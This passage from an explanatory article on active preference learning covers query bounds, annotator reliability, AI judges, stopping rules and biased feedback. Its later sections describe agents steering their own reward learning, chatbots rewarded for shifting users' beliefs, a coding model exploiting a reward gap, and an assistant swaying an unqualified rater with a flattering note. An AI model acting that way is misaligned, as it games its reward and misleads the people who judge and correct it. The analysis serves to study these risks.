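| Total regret | The smaller of √(AT) and A²D/Delta | d²/Delta |
| Number of queries | The smaller of T and A³D²/Delta² | d²/Delta² |
| Must know Delta in advance | No | Yes |

A gap limits the number of questions. Suppose AURORA's list contains the truly best draft and another draft, B. The true preference function puts the best draft ahead of B by at least Delta. Since B is on the list, some other function that fits the answers puts B level or ahead. The two functions therefore differ by at least Delta on this pair. Each answer reduces the room for such differences, so they can occur only a limited number of times.

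APPO's threshold works for a similar reason. Below it, any overestimate of an option's advantage is less than Delta, so the option the algorithm picks is less than Delta worse than the best. Every inferior option is at least Delta worse, so the algorithm must have picked the best one.

As the gap shrinks, the bound on queries grows faster than the bound on regret. With ten features and all constants set to 1, APPO's bounds are 200 units of regret and 400 queries at a gap of 0.5, 1,000 and 10,000 at a gap of 0.1, and 10,000 and a million at a gap of 0.01. If a user writes 10,000 emails in total, the learner could ask about every one without exceeding the query bound at a gap of 0.1.

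Sekhari and colleagues prove that some problems require this many questions. For any algorithm whose worst-case regret is of order √(AT), there is a problem with a gap of √(A/T) on which it must ask on the order of T questions. With four options and 10,000 rounds, that gap is 0.02. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) shows a related effect of noise in a simulation. Its noise margin is larger when questions are easier for the teacher. With a fixed number of questions, average error rose from 0.005 to 0.05 as the margin fell from 0.1 to 0.02.

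But when the gap is tiny, a wrong choice does little harm. Suppose the assistant must choose between the same two styles in every email, and each comparison burdens the user as much as losing 0.2 units of utility. If the styles differ by 1 unit, about 10 comparisons identify the better one with 95% confidence. Their total burden is 2 units, and using the better style gains 0.5 units per email over choosing at random, so the user breaks even after four emails. If the styles differ by 0.1 units, the assistant needs about 1,080 comparisons. Their total burden is 216 units and the gain is 0.05 units per email, so the user breaks even after 4,320 emails. AURORA would keep asking in both cases because it ignores how little is at stake.

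Often a few contexts have near-ties, so no single gap holds for every context. AURORA still works unchanged, but its bounds grow. Leaving out the same factors and the number of options, 50 contexts with near-ties add about 50 to the regret bound and about 50², or 2,500, to the query bound.

APPO's guarantee does not depend substantially on the number of options, which matters for language models. However, when the gap is unknown, Ji and colleagues suggest finding it by trying several values, which would itself use up questions. Their regret counts only the first option in each pair, although the second is random in every round. Their bounds also treat kappa as a constant, but it grows exponentially with the range of utilities.

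### Half the labels for a language model

Ji and colleagues adapted the idea to DPO. Their practical method, ADPO, collects a human label when the two responses have similar implicit rewards, and uses the model's own predictions to train on the other pairs. The table compares ADPO with ordinary DPO on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Human labels | Average on six benchmarks | TruthfulQA | School maths |
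|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 30.2 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| ADPO, lower threshold | 16,000 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 20.4 |

ADPO matched DPO with about half the labels, but DPO hardly improved after its first 35,700 labels, so the result is weak evidence that choosing the questions helps. ADPO's higher average comes mostly from TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods. With 16,000 labels, its maths score fell well below the starting model's. When Ji and colleagues left out the pairs that ADPO had labelled itself, the average never rose above 58.5 with up to 43,000 human labels.

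The theory behind APPO doesn't cover ADPO. APPO measures the uncertainty in its estimate for a pair, whereas ADPO treats every predicted near-tie as uncertain, even if the data already show that people are indifferent between the two options.

### The most reliable person isn't always the most informative

A company with several annotators must also decide whom to ask. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each person a separate reliability for each topic, since someone who judges legal answers well may be poor at judging music recommendations. For person j and topic k, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

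P(person j prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b_jk × [U(x, y) − U(x, y′)]))

where b_jk is the reliability. The information from one answer is now b_jk² × p(1 − p) × z zᵀ, where p is the chance that this person prefers y and z is the difference in features. Higher reliability increases the first factor but pushes p towards 0 or 1, which reduces the second. The table gives the product b² × p(1 − p) for two pairs of drafts.

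| Reliability | Picks better draft, utility difference 0.5 | Information | Picks better draft, utility difference 3 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.06 | 82% | 0.037 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.24 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.79 | 99.8% | 0.010 |

The most reliable person is by far the most informative for the near-tie but the least informative for the clear difference. In the second case she almost always picks the better draft, which shows that it is better but not by how much. The size of the difference can be estimated from how often people who sometimes err pick the worse draft. If the company only wants to know which draft is better, she is still the best person to ask.

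Liu and colleagues conclude that questions about law shouldn't go only to lawyers. This follows from their model, in which non-experts share the experts' utility but make random errors. If non-lawyers instead consistently prefer a confident but wrong answer, their choices will mislead the learner.

Their algorithm applies the D-optimal rule to questions and people together. It picks the combination with the highest value of

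1 + b_jk² × p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

where H is the total information so far. The rule ignores what each person charges. For the near-tie in the table, someone with a reliability of 2 provides about 3.3 times as much information as someone with a reliability of 1. If she costs five times as much, the company would do better to buy five answers from the other person, provided that these answers are independent.

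In a simulation with 20 annotators and 1,000 comparisons, the error in the estimated weights was 1.25 when the learner chose both questions and people, 1.48 when it chose only questions, 2.16 when it chose only people, and 3.30 when it chose at random. The gains were much smaller on PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings of chatbot responses, where the learner chose among 14 groups of annotators. The researchers used each learned reward model to pick the best of two to four responses and averaged the human scores of its picks. When the learner asked 50 questions at a time, the average was 69.7 when it chose both questions and groups, 68.7 when it chose at random, and 68.4 when it chose only questions.

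### Learning reliability and preference together

The company usually has to estimate reliability from the same kind of answers that reveal preferences. The model's probabilities depend only on reliability multiplied by the difference in utility, so doubling every weight in the utility function and halving everyone's reliability leaves them unchanged, and no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

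Liu and colleagues set the scale by fixing everyone's reliability on the first topic at 1. Fixing one person's reliability on one topic would be enough. Fixing everyone's is a much stronger assumption, because it makes all annotators equally reliable on that topic. If one annotator is actually twice as reliable as another on that topic, the model's comparison of them on other topics will be wrong too.

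An annotator with unusual taste can also look unreliable. If most annotators like warm emails and one likes formal ones, a model with a single utility function will treat many of his choices as errors. The selection rule may then send him fewer questions. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues argue that researchers must first decide whether to estimate an average utility, a separate one for each group or person, or a compromise acceptable to all.

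### Sending the hard cases to people

A language model that labels examples in place of a person, known as an AI judge, costs much less per answer. It can handle the easy cases and leave the rest to people, if the company can tell which are which. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the judge's likely mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and rank the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
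3. They keep the labels with strong agreement, reverse those with the strongest disagreement, and send the next most doubtful pairs to people.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, then repeat the process.

On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The method avoided at least 93% of the human labelling, but its reward models still mispredicted people's preferences on 10% to 12% of test pairs. Per label, targeted labelling improved accuracy 16 times as much as random labelling on conversations and 5 times as much on summaries.

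Choosing the right pairs wasn't enough by itself. When Xu and colleagues no longer repeated the human labels in the training data or removed doubtful AI labels, accuracy on conversations after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. They also found no clear benefit from splitting the human labels into many small batches. They recommend about two, because each batch adds waiting and retraining.

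An AI judge may err mostly in one direction. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two people checked a judge's verdicts on 741 facts about meeting summaries. Where the two agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had been too lenient in 84 cases and too strict in nine. If the company had people check only the judge's rejections, it would miss most of these mistakes.

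An LLM judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to which cases need checking. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked a GPT-5.6 model to predict the rolls of weighted dice from descriptions. The model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was so detailed that its predictions were almost exact.

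Lail's alternative counts each prediction by the judge as some number of human labels, and a statistical model learns that number from existing data. Suppose a prediction counts as five labels, and the judge expects people to be evenly split on a draft. Total uncertainty is about the same whether nobody has labelled the draft or 45 people have labelled it and are split about evenly. But another human label would be useful in the first case, because the prediction could easily be wrong, and would add almost nothing in the second.

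Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs went to people, the method removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing pairs by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, a statistically indistinguishable result from that of Lail's method. The judge was about equally trustworthy on all the pairs, so this test couldn't be used to tell whether estimating trust separately for each pair helps.

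Other methods limit the judge's error rate directly. *SCOPE* (2026) accepts a judge's choice between two responses only when its confidence is high enough to keep the error rate below a limit set by the user. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to larger sets of responses. Its method first makes a shortlist that probably contains the response people prefer, then picks one or abstains. If the limit is 5% and the method accepts the judge's choice in 7,000 of 10,000 cases, the company needs 70% fewer human labels and should expect at most about 350 errors among the accepted cases. A stricter limit reduces errors but leaves more cases for people to label. Such guarantees generally require new cases to resemble those used to set the confidence threshold.

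### When to stop

The company could stop paying for answers when the learner stops improving. Xu and colleagues suggest stopping when the pairs selected for people to compare no longer show clear features that would explain a preference. Neither sign proves that the remaining error is small. In the earlier example with four groups of drafts, the learner using uncertainty sampling fitted all its labels perfectly but stopped improving at twice the best possible error rate.

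Confidence intervals provide a more principled rule. If the assistant estimates that its chosen draft is 0.2 better than the only alternative, with a margin of error of 0.25, the alternative can be at most 0.05 better. A company willing to lose 0.1 per email can therefore stop asking, even though the interval includes zero and AURORA would still ask.

The intervals must allow for repeated checking. If a learner checks an ordinary 95% interval at 20 evenly spaced points, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of them excludes the truth. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that a wider region contains the true weights in every round at once, with probability at least 1 − delta. The learner can therefore check after each answer and stop whenever it likes. After t rounds, the square of the region's radius is of order

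kappa × [log(1/delta) + d × log(t/d)]

plus a small constant. Because kappa can be so large, a learner that relies on this region may go on asking long after its choices are good enough. The region also depends on the features and the Bradley-Terry model being right, and on the user's preferences staying the same. If her taste changes after AURORA has stopped asking, it receives no answers that could reveal the change.

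A random test sample avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose the company asks users for 200 random comparisons, keeps them out of training, and finds that the assistant predicts 146 of them correctly. Its accuracy on such pairs is 73%, give or take 6 percentage points. This may be as good as possible, since even an assistant that knew the true utilities would be right only 73% of the time if the drafts in every pair differed in utility by 1.

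The company can find out how much the assistant can still improve by asking users some of the questions twice. If users choose the better draft 73% of the time, their two answers will match about 61% of the time. If the answers match 90% of the time, users must be choosing the better draft about 95% of the time, and an assistant with 73% accuracy can still improve a lot. This works only if users judge the drafts afresh the second time.

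## What if the answers are biased, or shaped by the learner?

People can give the same wrong answer to a question twice. More data reduces the effect of random errors, but it makes a learner more confident in consistent ones.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

In the coactive bound, steady slack leaves some regret that more data can't remove. Whether a user's lapses produce steady slack depends on both when and how often they occur.

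Suppose one user of the email assistant sends a random half of her drafts unread and perfects the rest. At alpha = 0.5, the slack is half the gap between the draft and the best email for an unread draft, and minus half the gap for a perfected one. The slacks average to zero, so the bound on expected regret falls towards zero. Another user, who seems more diligent, perfects every draft that is more than 0.1 below the best but ignores smaller flaws. Once all the drafts are exactly 0.1 below the best, she stops editing and the assistant stops learning. Her slack is then 0.05 per draft, and the regret stays at 0.1.

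Slips that damage good drafts are also hard to offset, because an edit can't gain more than the gap, which means slack can't go below −(1 − alpha) times the gap. When the draft is already the best possible, any change can only add slack. If the user perfects each draft but then loses 0.05 through typos, the bound levels off at 0.05.

Positive and negative slack cancel in this bound because each unit of lost utility counts equally. For convex losses, Shivaswamy and Joachims multiply each slack by the steepness of the loss in that round, which can range from 0 to a limit G. Suppose a draft to a friend and a draft to a client each have a gap of 1, and the user perfects the first but sends the second unread. At alpha = 0.5, the slacks are −0.5 and 0.5. If the steepness is 0 for the friend's draft and 2 for the client's, the weighted slacks are 0 and 1, which don't cancel. Because the proof has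 to allow for such cases, the bound for convex losses counts only positive slack.

This is a limitation of the proof for that algorithm, and a developer can avoid it by running the ordinary preference perceptron instead. Regret is never negative, so a loss with steepness of at most G can't exceed G times the regret. Multiplying the perceptron's regret bound by G therefore bounds the loss, and good edits still offset lapses. But a low average regret can include a few very large ones. An average of 0.1 could mean 0.1 on every email, or 2 on one email in twenty and 0 on the rest. The average squared loss is 0.01 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

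### Why clicks can unsettle a good ranking

Clicks on search results cause this problem when the outputs are already good. If the ranking is right, a click on the top result changes nothing, but an accidental click further down moves a worse result up.

Suppose result A is better than result B. When A is on top, the user clicks only on B in 10% of searches. When B is on top, she clicks only on A in 30% of searches, because she often settles for whatever comes first, a habit called position bias. The preference perceptron keeps A on top for 10 searches on average, until a click on B reverses the order. B then stays on top for 3.3 searches on average. The ranking is therefore wrong a quarter of the time, no matter how many searches the system has seen, because a single click on B alone is always enough to reverse the correct order.

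Now suppose the system puts A and B in random order for each search. Users click A from the lower position in 15% of searches, and B from the lower position in 5%. A therefore gains one step on B every ten searches, and after 1,000 searches it leads by about 100 steps. Random order puts B on top half the time, but the harm is small because the system swaps only neighbouring results. Swapping less often would reduce the harm further, but in this example A builds up a lead only if the system reverses its preferred order in more than 25% of searches.

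*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* adds small random changes like these to the rankings that a coactive learner presents. The paper proves bounds on the new algorithm's average regret. In a live study with users of a search engine, the algorithm substantially outperformed existing methods. The study is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the biases came from real people. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* uses randomization to collect training data, and proves that position doesn't affect the resulting preferences under two assumptions about users. It also checks those assumptions on a real search engine.

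A company can also measure position bias and correct for it. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes an experiment that randomly swaps the first result with the one in position k. Because the swaps are random, the results shown in the two positions are equally relevant on average, so any difference in clicks comes from position. If results get 1,000 clicks in first place and 250 in fifth place over the same number of searches, a click in fifth place should count four times as much as one in first. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) proposes this kind of weighting for position bias and other effects, such as users' trust in the search engine. Beygelzimer and colleagues' active learner uses the same correction.

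Some learners work despite position bias. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (2006) simulated users of Osmot, a search engine that learns from clicks and rephrased queries, and found that it tolerated their strong preference for higher-ranked results.

### Corrupted answers

Some wrong answers, such as fraudulent clicks, don't fit any model of honest users. Theorists account for them by letting an adversary change answers, with a limit C on the total corruption. For dueling bandits with a Condorcet winner, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* proves that corruption adds at most 2C to the bound on total regret. In the earlier example, where nine inferior options each lose to the winner 60% of the time, the bound after a million rounds is about 6,100 without corruption and about 8,100 with corruption totalling 1,000. Average regret still tends to zero as long as corruption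 affects a shrinking share of the answers.

A user who is still discovering her own taste is a milder case, because her errors should shrink with experience. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, let the user misjudge the difference in utility between two options in round t by at most a constant times

t^(rho − 1)

for some rho between 0 and 1. A smaller rho means that she improves faster. With rho = 0.75 and a constant of 1, she can be wrong by 1 in the first round and by 0.1 in round 10,000. Her total error over T rounds is at most of order T^rho.

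Cheng and colleagues prove that total regret must be at least of order

d × the larger of √T and T^rho

in the worst case, where d is the number of dimensions that describe an option. Their algorithm, RoSMID, matches this up to logarithms when utility is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards around a single best option. Errors that shrink at least as fast as 1/√t therefore don't change the rate of learning. At rho = 0.75, average regret falls like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four.

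Surprisingly, the lower bound has the same order as earlier bounds for the same total amount of arbitrary corruption, including one in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024). So knowing that the user improves may not help at all. Cheng and colleagues say only that their result hints at this, because the earlier bounds cover different kinds of options and utility.

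Their proof starts with a learner that receives scores from a user whose errors completely hide a mild preference. Suppose drafts can be slightly warm or slightly cool, and the user's ideal is either 0.32 towards warm or 0.32 towards cool. In both cases, her misjudgment exactly cancels the effect of warmth, so she scores drafts as though she didn't care about it. The misjudgment can do this without ever exceeding 0.1, because the preference is also small, and the model allows errors of that size in all of the first 10,000 rounds. The learner can do no better than a neutral draft, which loses about 0.05 per email, or 500 in total.

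RoSMID learns more slowly when rho is large, so it needs rho as an input. If a developer doesn't know rho, slower learning gives more protection but increases regret when the answers are honest. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, average regret tends to zero if total corruption grows more slowly than T^0.75. With a step size proportional to 1/T^0.75, the learner tolerates corruption up to about T^0.875, but on some problems its regret is at least of order T^0.75 even without corruption. Over 10,000 rounds, that is regret on the order of 1,000, compared with 100 for the larger step size.

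### Users who are still making up their minds

The learner can also wait until the user knows what she likes. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), the system keeps a region of possible weights and uses each choice to cut part of it away. As the region shrinks, a small error by the user could cut away the true weights, so the system gives her enough experience to make her estimate accurate before it makes the next cut. Cheng and colleagues' lower bound shows that this method's regret has the best possible dependence on T.

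Both approaches assume that the user's taste stays the same while her knowledge of it improves. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed partway through. Larger changes reduced the advantage of chosen questions over random ones. Active learning could still recover faster than random questions when there were few features, or when the change came early and left fewer outdated answers to outweigh.

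### What pooled answers estimate

When people disagree, their combined answers can mislead even if every answer is honest. The standard reward model in Liu, Shi and Sun's survey fits a single utility function to everyone's choices. Suppose 60% of users prefer draft A to draft B by 3 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 10 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A 95% of the time and the second group almost never does, so A wins 57% of the choices. The fitted utility is therefore 0.29 higher for A, even though the average of the users' own utilities is 2.2 higher for B.

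This happens because the chance that someone chooses the option they prefer levels off as the utility difference grows, so a very strong preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one. Pooled comparisons therefore work more like a vote than an average of utilities. A vote may be what the developer wants, especially since it's unclear whether one person's unit of utility equals another's. But a developer who wants to avoid serious harm to a minority can't rely on a vote.

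With more than two drafts, the result also depends on which pairs the learner queries. If every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the fitted model ranks the drafts by total wins, which puts the Borda winner first. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three, all three drafts tie. If the learner instead queries only A against B and B against C, the fitted model ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when A actually beats C only a third of the time. An active learner's choice of queries can therefore decide the winner, even if every answer is honest and nobody intends it.

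### When steering the answers pays

A learner can also have a reason to influence what it is told. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues study an agent that learns its goal while acting and is scored against the goal it ends up with. Such an agent scores higher if it learns an easy goal.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. A banker's career is worth 10 by the banker standard, and a doctor's career is worth 1 by the doctor standard. The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so asking the mother gives a score of 10 and asking the father gives 1. If asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under either standard, the child still asks her and scores 9, accepting the penalty to get the answer it wants.

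Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would rule out different amounts of this steering:

- A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the goal it expects to learn, averaged over the possible answers.
- A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can at most reveal those facts.

In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if

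P(goal | history) = sum over worlds of P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

where the history is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent can affect how much it finds out about the world, but P(goal | world) is fixed.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child expects the same mixture of goals whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child's choice of parent still determines the goal when the parents would disagree, so the process is influenceable. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable.

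An unriggable process can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it wants the other side to win. Either way, it is equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

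Armstrong and colleagues tested simple agents in a small grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The agent could visit either parent, collect money for the banker's reward of 10, or collect a stethoscope for the doctor's reward of 1. If it asked neither parent, it gave each goal a probability of one half. They took the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared the ordinary agent with one that always used the answer the mother would have given.

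| What the agent knows about the answers | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Its own expected score | Its true score | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a coin toss | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
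| Both say the same, but it doesn't know what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for a system that learns from people. The agent knows what answer it would get, and avoids asking because that answer would lower its score.

### Do language models have this incentive?

The argument applies only to an agent that considers future feedback when it acts. The preference perceptron doesn't, since it always presents the output with the highest current score. It may influence the user by accident, but its objective doesn't reward doing so.

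A chatbot trained on the rating at the end of a conversation, by contrast, can get a higher rating by giving a better answer or by changing what the user believes before she rates it, and the training rewards both. Cursor's coding model learned to ask questions instead of making risky changes. Like the agent that asks nobody, it avoided situations in which it would get a bad score. But it was exploiting a gap in the reward, and there is no sign that it changed what users wanted.

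As a general remedy for steering, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed policy, or had never been switched on. They compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward someone would have written and put in an envelope if the agent had been off. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so no longer changes the goal. The comparison agent in the table works this way.

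For a chatbot, a developer would have to estimate what the user would have wanted without the conversation, which nobody observes. They could approximate this by asking the user before the conversation starts, or by having people who took no part in it judge the answers. Neither method works well if a good conversation gives the user sound reasons to change her mind.

Offline RLHF removes one way for the model to influence its feedback, because people made their choices before its training began, but it also gives up the benefits of fresh feedback. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a harder tradeoff, since a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, but preventing such changes requires people to get a great deal right in advance.

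### Users who can't tell which output is better

Suppose the assistant drafts an email to a client in Japanese, which the user can't read. She can see how long the email is and how neat it looks, but not whether it is polite. If she chooses between two drafts at random, her choices mainly slow the assistant's learning. By the reliability factor used earlier, someone with a reliability of 0.1 gives about a hundredth as much information about a near-tie as someone with a reliability of 1.

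If she consistently picks the shorter draft even when it is worse, the assistant learns the wrong utilities. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that her choices depend on the difference in true utility, but here they depend on the difference in length. If the polite draft is better by 3 units and she picks the shorter, curt one 73% of the time, the fitted utility of the curt draft is 1 unit higher. More comparisons make this estimate more precise but don't correct the error.

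Biased edits can break coactive learning's assumption that her edits close part of the gap between the draft and the best email, with little slack. Suppose she shortens every draft and so removes the courtesies. The regret bound holds for any weights w*, as long as the slack is measured with the same weights. If the weights describe what looks good to her, she has no slack, and the assistant becomes very good at producing emails that look right to her. If they describe what serves her with the client, the slack is large in every round and regret need not fall.

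A labeler's bias can be impossible to detect from her labels. If she accepts every email under 100 words and rejects the rest, a simple rule fits all her answers, and CAL will find it quickly. CAL's guarantee requires a candidate rule that matches the truth, but CAL has found a rule that matches her labels. Agnostic methods have the same problem because they also measure error against the labels.

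Her ignorance also gives the assistant more influence. If it adds an English note saying the email is very polite, she may approve it for that reason. Her approval then depends on what the assistant told her, so the learning process is no longer uninfluenceable. To find out whether the emails are good, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on her judgment, such as a Japanese speaker's opinion of a random sample or a record of how clients reply.
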